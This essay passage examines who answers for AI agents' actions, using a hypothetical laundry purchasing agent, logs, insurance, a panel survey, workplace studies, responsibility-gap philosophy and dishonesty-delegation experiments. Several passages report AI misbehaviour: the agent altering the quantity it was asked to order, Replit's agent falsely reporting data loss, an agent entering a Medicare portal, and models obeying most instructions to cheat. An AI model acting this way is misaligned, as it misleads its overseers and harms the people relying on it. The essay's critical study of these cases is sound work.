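| Permission | Buy equipment from approved suppliers, up to $20,000 a day; Marsh granted it on 2 February |
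| Attempted action | Order 100 machines at $1,000 each, total $100,000 |
| Automatic check | Over the limit; order held for the owner |
| Human decision | Marsh refused at 10:58, after opening the instruction and the order |
| Result | No order sent |

An outsider could tell from this entry that Reilly asked for the right number, that the agent changed it, and that Marsh's limit stopped the order. If Marsh had approved the order, the entry would show that she had the instruction in front of her at the time. If the log left out the instruction and the permission, it would show only that an agent tried to spend $100,000, and the laundry could not prove whether Reilly or the software had made the mistake.

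The payment system should write the entry, because an agent's report may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly reported that a customer's data was permanently lost. An agent's stated reasons deserve caution for the same reason. Dayos stores a chain of reasoning and a confidence score for every request its agent resolves alone. These can help a reviewer find a misreading, but they come from the same model that may have misread the request.

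An organisation also needs someone to read its logs. OpenAI had records of its agent entering the Medicare portal, but its security team took up to eight weeks to write up the incident.

### Insurance

A company can pay an insurer to bear part of the risk, as Doctronic does for its prescription renewals in Utah, but it cannot assume that its existing policies will cover an agent. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm arising from generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry, wrote the exclusion. These policies cover injury and damage to other people, so they would not have paid for the laundry's 90 surplus machines even without the exclusion.

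Some insurers sell separate cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer covering this risk has reason to ask about spending limits and logs before it sets a price, so it might examine an agent more closely than the agent's owner does. But the insurer only pays claims, so Reilly's customers, waiting for a branch to open, would still need someone at the laundry to explain the delay.

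### A panel on agents as decision makers

In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who responded, 21 (72%) agreed or strongly agreed, five (17%) disagreed or strongly disagreed, and three (10%) were neutral. Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe wrote up the results in an article that SmarterArticles summarises.

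Those who agreed mostly worried that describing software as a decision maker would give organisations an excuse. Amit Shah, who runs the software company Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction" that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility.

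Tshilidzi Marwala, of United Nations University, strongly disagreed and said that such governance does not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh, of the investment firm Apollo, would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but thought doing so "may be just fine" elsewhere. There is a good practical argument on their side. An agent does choose its own steps, and a company that pretends otherwise may give it an access token with broad permissions and trust it to follow instructions. The payment limit and the log entry are useful because the agent may do something nobody told it to do.

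Chesterman's distinction resolves much of the disagreement. He said an agent can be autonomous in the engineering sense without being morally or legally autonomous. A company can therefore design its controls for software that makes choices and still refuse to accept "the agent decided" as an answer. The vote records the opinions of a panel that the two publishers chose, so it does not settle which kind of governance works.

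Some experimental evidence supports the majority's concern about language. The BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy's research arm, ran a randomised experiment on what happens when companies present AI as an employee instead of a tool. Humanising the AI could shift accountability away from individuals and lower the quality of their reviews. People also escalated more problems. If the laundry introduced its agent as a new colleague in purchasing, Marsh might check its orders less carefully, even though her name was still in the register.

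Renieris and her co-authors recommend naming a human accountable for every decision. They also recommend governing the whole system, so that responsibility reaches the developer and the company that deploys the agent as well as the people who set its task. SmarterArticles objects that the two recommendations are in tension, because a company can name someone much more easily than it can share out responsibility. A court or a newspaper will then start with the named person, who could become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, designated on the organisation chart before any accident has happened.

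### Workers who answer for software

Lee, Lee and Mutlu studied how accountability works for people who already use AI in their jobs. They interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each. Six were doctors, five worked in banking or lending, and five worked in or under systems that organised other people's work, such as shift-scheduling software. All had used their system for at least three months, and they demonstrated it during the interviews.

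The doctors treated AI as an assistant. It might flag a possible bleed on a scan, but they made the diagnosis and took responsibility for it. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when an image was poor or unlike its training images, so that he would know when to distrust it.

In lending, AI was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and a banker told the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer recalled that when one of two friends in very similar situations was approved and the other refused, he could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical problem or a natural disaster. From experience, the managers believed that the refusals missed something, but the software gave them little opportunity to add it. In the 1990s, Countrywide had let only its underwriters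 refuse loans, and they could at least give their own reasons.

The third role was manager. At one restaurant chain the software assigned people to stations, and someone visited weekly to check that they followed the assignments. A recruiting director could depart from the software's recommendation but had to justify himself to the team. He said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Nobody had formally taken away these workers' power to decide, but it had become harder to use.

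Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem accountability-authority asymmetry. In their terms, authority belongs to whoever issues a decision, and accountability belongs to whoever must justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences. The asymmetry arises when some or all of the authority moves to the software while accountability stays with the worker. It was clearest among the bankers. Better explanations would help the bankers only if customers could use them, for instance to learn which change to an application might lead to approval.

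The study is small, and almost everyone in each role came from one line of work, so the bankers' difficulties might come from banking as much as from software that decides. The researchers did not interview the executives who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. The systems were decision-support software, not agents that carry out open-ended tasks, and the bankers were not named owners in Marsh's sense because they had never approved the software's limits. The study shows how people can be held accountable for decisions they don't control, but it cannot show how often this happens to people who own agents.

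Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić reached much the same conclusion in a longer study. After several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, they reported in July 2026 that companies expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. According to SmarterArticles, they found that having to explain the software's answer tended to become pressure to accept it when workers could not keep learning from the people they explained it to.

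### What a fair owner would need

Whether it is fair to blame Marsh depends on what the laundry gives her besides the title. According to London Business School's *Who's in charge?*, people who oversee AI need time, authority and enough understanding to stop it.

Marsh needs to know what the agent can access, how it performed in tests and when it changes. The developer holds much of this information. IMDA tells companies to consider how little they can see of an agent from an outside supplier. The laundry could ask for notice of new versions in its contract, but a small customer may not get it. If the developer changes the model without telling anyone, Marsh should not have to answer for the change, though she may have to explain why she let an agent whose model could change without notice spend $20,000 a day.

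She needs enough time to oversee the agent's work. Reviewing 2,000 actions a day at 20 seconds each would take her about 11 hours. She can realistically review the orders that the limit holds back, a sample of the others and any complaints, provided the company treats this as part of her job and does not add it to an already full week.

She also needs to be able to switch the agent off without asking permission, and to know how the branches will order supplies while it is off. Knight Capital had given its staff no clear instructions on when to disconnect faulty software. An owner who expects trouble for stopping a useful agent will hesitate, like the workers who followed the scheduling software because they had to justify departing from it. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people from dismissal for overriding a platform's software, and a company could promise its agents' owners the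 same protection.

With all this, Marsh can fairly answer for the limits she set and any warnings she ignored. But if the managing director bought the agent against her advice or refused to pay for a log, he should answer for that decision, so the register should record it under his name.

The company should also check how well its named owners perform. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, criticises regulators for examining algorithms closely while trusting the people who supervise them, and he wants the same standards for both. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Neither measure alone proves carelessness. But if Marsh has approved 300 held orders in a row, each within three seconds, the laundry should find out whether her limit is too low or her workload too heavy before it blames her.

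## The debate over whether machine actions leave no one responsible, 2004 to 2026

Suppose Helen Marsh had all the time, information and authority she needed, the developer had tested the purchasing agent carefully, and the agent still did harm that neither could have foreseen. It might then be unfair to blame either of them. Philosophers disagree about whether such responsibility gaps exist and how much they matter. If they do exist, it is harder to reject the maxim on the grounds that a person is responsible for whatever the computer does.

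### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In a 1996 essay, Helen Nissenbaum argued that people still deserved blame for what computers did, but that they were becoming harder to find and easier to excuse. She named four barriers to holding them accountable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applies these barriers to machine learning, where software derives its rules from data.

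She called one barrier "many hands". Several teams usually write a large program, often using parts from other companies, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds the people who collect the data and those who choose, train and test the model. Many of them start from a model that another company has trained.

Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard of software that nobody has to answer for. A third is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which causes the injury but has no intentions. Air Canada's defence in its chatbot case came close to this. The last is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does. The laundry's supplier limited its responsibility in this way by capping damages at $600.

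Cooper and colleagues show how these excuses can work together. Suppose a tumour-detection program is right 94% of the time. If it misses a patient's tumour, the developer can say that a 6% error rate was expected. If it does worse than promised, the developer can call that a bug. Either answer draws attention away from the people who decided that 94% was good enough and who should have checked whether the program still achieved it.

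These barriers can weaken. Goetze explains on the Blog of the APA that software often discriminates because it learns from records of biased human decisions. Cooper and colleagues write that many researchers came to expect developers to find and correct this discrimination, rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable feature of the data. Whether an error counts as inevitable therefore depends partly on what people demand of developers.

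### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made a more radical claim, that even a perfect investigation would sometimes find nobody to blame. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument runs as follows:

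1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so she answers for how she uses it. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour by trial and error while it works. Its makers cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, and some mistakes are a necessary part of learning.
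4. Often the operator cannot supervise the machine either, because it has information she lacks or works too fast.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.
6. Society will not give up such machines, so morality and the law must find a way to deal with the gap.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. His argument is more convincing about blame, since strict liability requires no fault.

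The argument can apply to an AI agent even if its model doesn't change while the agent is working. Matthias points out that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, contain no readable list of rules. People can learn how a network behaves only by testing it, and an agent will encounter situations that nobody tested.

### Blame for using the machine

An obvious reply to Matthias is that the people who chose to sell the lift and those who chose to install it are to blame for those choices, because they could have known that a learning machine makes mistakes. We similarly blame a driver for setting out when she knows her brakes are failing, even though she cannot predict where she will crash. The reply is an objection to step 5, because people controlled whether the machine would be running at all, even though nobody controlled the particular action.

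The reply resolves many apparent responsibility gaps. For example, Uber could have foreseen a pedestrian in the road and a distracted driver, even though it could not have predicted exactly how its software would classify Elaine Herzberg.

Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling a dangerous lift without adequate warnings, but his best counterargument is that using an unpredictable machine can be the right choice. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for remote areas without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to raise false alarms rather than miss a cancer. If it wrongly tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, she may suffer badly, but nobody was wrong to use it. Requiring a pathologist to check each result would defeat the program's purpose. Knowing its error rate would not help either, since the rate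 does not show which patient will get the wrong result.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such cases exist but do not find them troubling. A bridge may also collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller think society can accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an agreed standard of care. Engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. Without a standard, it is hard to tell whether an accident was due to negligence.

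Another proposal is that someone accept responsibility in advance. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, cite a suggestion that a person of high standing could do this for military robots, and note that some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to take responsibility for accidents. This replaces the control that step 1 requires with consent. Matthias could answer that consent does not create fault. Marsh can promise to explain what the agent does, and the laundry can promise to pay for it, but neither promise would mean Marsh had done anything wrong. The proposal therefore works for accountability and liability but not for blame.

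### Denying that there is a gap

Philosophers have not settled whether the gap exists. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists five works that question or deny it. One is Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), whose argument John Danaher summarises in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If people can trace a harm to someone, they can hold that person responsible. If they cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target of blame, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. Either way, there is no gap for step 6 to deal with.

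Matthias agrees that some accidents are nobody's fault. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society shares the cost. But he expects learning machines to make such cases much more common. Learning machines also differ from storms because people build them and profit from them. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child. Telling the parents that they are wrong to demand a culprit does not settle who should explain the accident to them.

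*Find the Gap* (2024) disputes step 1 instead. It argues that people often lack full knowledge or control of what they do, and others hold them responsible anyway. The bakery driver who forgot his handbrake, for example, is still to blame. The paper agrees with Tigard that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices but argues that he does not explain what justifies them. It justifies them on the grounds that holding people responsible helps them become more responsible, so the driver will probably check the handbrake next time.

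A defender of Matthias could reply that the driver could have checked the first time too, whereas a manufacturer that has already taken every reasonable precaution has no such lapse to correct. Blaming it to encourage still more care would be the kind of injustice Matthias wants to avoid. This is a good answer about blame, but it gives the manufacturer no reason to refuse questions. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) treats demanding answers as one way people locate responsibility. Questioning a blameless manufacturer does it little injustice, and the answers may show that its precautions were less reasonable than they seemed.

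### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of at least four gaps.

| What can be missing | How AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: someone who deserves blame | It makes outcomes harder to predict and control | No individual could have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
| Moral accountability: people's ability to explain their actions to one another | They rely on results they do not understand | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
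| Public accountability: officials' duty to explain their actions to the public | Power moves to technical staff and outside companies, whose work is harder to examine | A government bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility: the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Designers and users may not recognise this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it | A manager considers only a product's technical benefits |

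This challenges step 1, which treats responsibility as a single thing that depends on control, and step 3, which treats learning machines as the source of the problem. Large organisations can produce all four gaps without learning machines. Robodebt, for example, used simple arithmetic and still left a gap in public accountability.

The four gaps also need different remedies. Software that explains its results might help the doctor, but it would not make a private contractor disclose how a benefits system works. Stricter liability could get a victim compensated without making a manager think about harm beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose designing the software and the organisation around it together, so that the combined system responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people involved. They call this "meaningful human control" but only sketch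 how it would work.

They also call Matthias a fatalist who considers the gap intractable. This is a little unfair, since he ends by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation. His best answer to them is that closing the other gaps could leave his own open, because even a perfect explanation after an accident does not show that anybody could have prevented it.

### Gaps that might be welcome

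Danaher accepts that there are gaps but challenges the assumption in step 6 that society should always try to close them. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients who need it may feel guilty whichever she chooses. If software made the choice, nobody would have to feel that guilt, which Danaher thinks can be an advantage of autonomous machines.

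Matthias's side can answer that the family of the patient who did not get the bed would still want to know why. Somebody must also decide how the software ranks patients, so part of the burden only moves to an earlier stage. And besides troubling people who face tragic choices, the discomfort of being responsible discourages people from doing things they would be ashamed of.

### Delegating dishonesty

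In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran a set of experiments on what people do when a machine acts for them. They asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so participants could earn more by lying.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". Others trained the program by choosing a set of example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or always six. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A further experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

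| Method of reporting | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program rules | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train it | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The lowest figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial one notch towards profit was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

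Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without spelling out the lie. Someone who writes a rule has to tell the program to report a one as a six, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave that to the program. This is consistent with participants feeling less responsible, but the experiments do not show this directly. The researchers also asked about moral emotions, but the answers were inconclusive.

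A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" would not fall into Matthias's gap, because she could foresee what kind of thing the program would do and chose it. The dial made it easier for her to deny her intent, but it gave her no real excuse.

The results for the dial may not carry over to today's AI agents, whose users usually write instructions in ordinary language. When 390 participants did this in another experiment, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the participants' own description. That is close to the figure for rules and far below the one for the dial. Participants also did not clearly ask for more cheating from an AI model than from a human helper. In a further experiment about declaring income for tax, participants on average intended a machine to declare slightly less of their income than a person would (82.9% versus 85.0%).

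The helpers differed much more. People obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. AI models obeyed about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may differ for current ones. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. An employee may refuse a manager's dishonest order, and the manager may lose that check by giving the order to software instead.

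Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Delegating to humans can also make people behave worse. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people tended to choose human agents who would give the least money to others, and donations fell.

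### Can a computer give reasons?

According to the maxim's first sentence, a computer can never be held accountable. The truth of that claim depends on whether an AI system could give reasons and suffer a penalty. Victims often want compensation too, although that is a matter of liability.

AI systems come closest to giving reasons, as MYCIN did by displaying its rules. But Lima and colleagues warn that explanations produced after a decision can be nonsensical or give people a false sense of control. They also argue that when software appears to give reasons, it may seem blameworthy, which helps its developer escape blame. In research they cite, people blamed AI systems and human judges about equally for bail decisions.

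Accountability also requires a justification, and a true description of how a program reached its result may not provide one. A loan officer who accepts an applicant's objection can change her mind and treat the next applicant differently. An AI model can output a promise to do the same, but its developer and the bank control whether it can treat later applicants differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernd Stahl holds that computers cannot reason morally because they do not understand the information they process. In 2006 Moor described a "full ethical agent" that could make ethical judgements and justify them, and he considered it an open empirical question whether anyone could build one.

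### Can a computer suffer a penalty?

The usual objection to punishing a computer is that it cannot suffer, but the same is true of companies, which regulators regularly fine. A company has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", in a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote. According to Danaher, Christian List has used this comparison to suggest that some AI systems could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, as organisations do.

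The comparison with companies shows that penalising an entity can be useful even if it cannot feel pain. But a fine affects a company's conduct because the people who own and run it do not want to lose money. Those people can also testify, apologise or resign. An AI system has no such people inside it, so a fine would have to reach its owner or developer, whom a regulator can fine directly.

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Andy Masley rejects the idea that software is less accountable than people. He argues that when a large company's software causes harm, the problem is easier to identify, the company is easier to press for changes, and the software is easier to reprogram. He has a good point about correction, since a bank can fix a program more easily than it can correct a thousand careless loan officers. But in his account the software is only repaired, while the company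 faces the pressure and has to answer for the harm.

### Can a computer pay?

A computer cannot pay compensation today because it owns nothing. A legislature could change that by making some AI systems legal persons, as companies are, so that they could own money and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. Lima and colleagues note that such proposals have met much opposition.

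One objection is that legal personhood would protect the owners. Suppose the laundry's purchasing agent were a legal person with $500 in its account. If it mistakenly ordered 100 washing machines, it would owe the seller $100,000 but could pay only $500. The seller could try to get its machines back but would bear the rest of the loss. The laundry, which chose the agent and gave it the job, might owe nothing. Companies can already shield their owners this way, but people still direct a company, and courts can sometimes hold owners liable for abusing the arrangement.

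Personhood would also leave the other parts of accountability unchanged. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count it among the legal solutions that may provide compensation while neglecting people's moral responsibility for what AI does. Joanna Bryson goes further and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees no coherent reason to build machines with the capacities of a moral agent, though she thinks people may well be able to.

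Supporters of personhood could propose that every AI person hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do. That would protect the seller, but the money would most likely have to come from the laundry or the developer. A law could just as well require the laundry to insure its agent, and the seller could then recover its loss without the agent being treated as a person.
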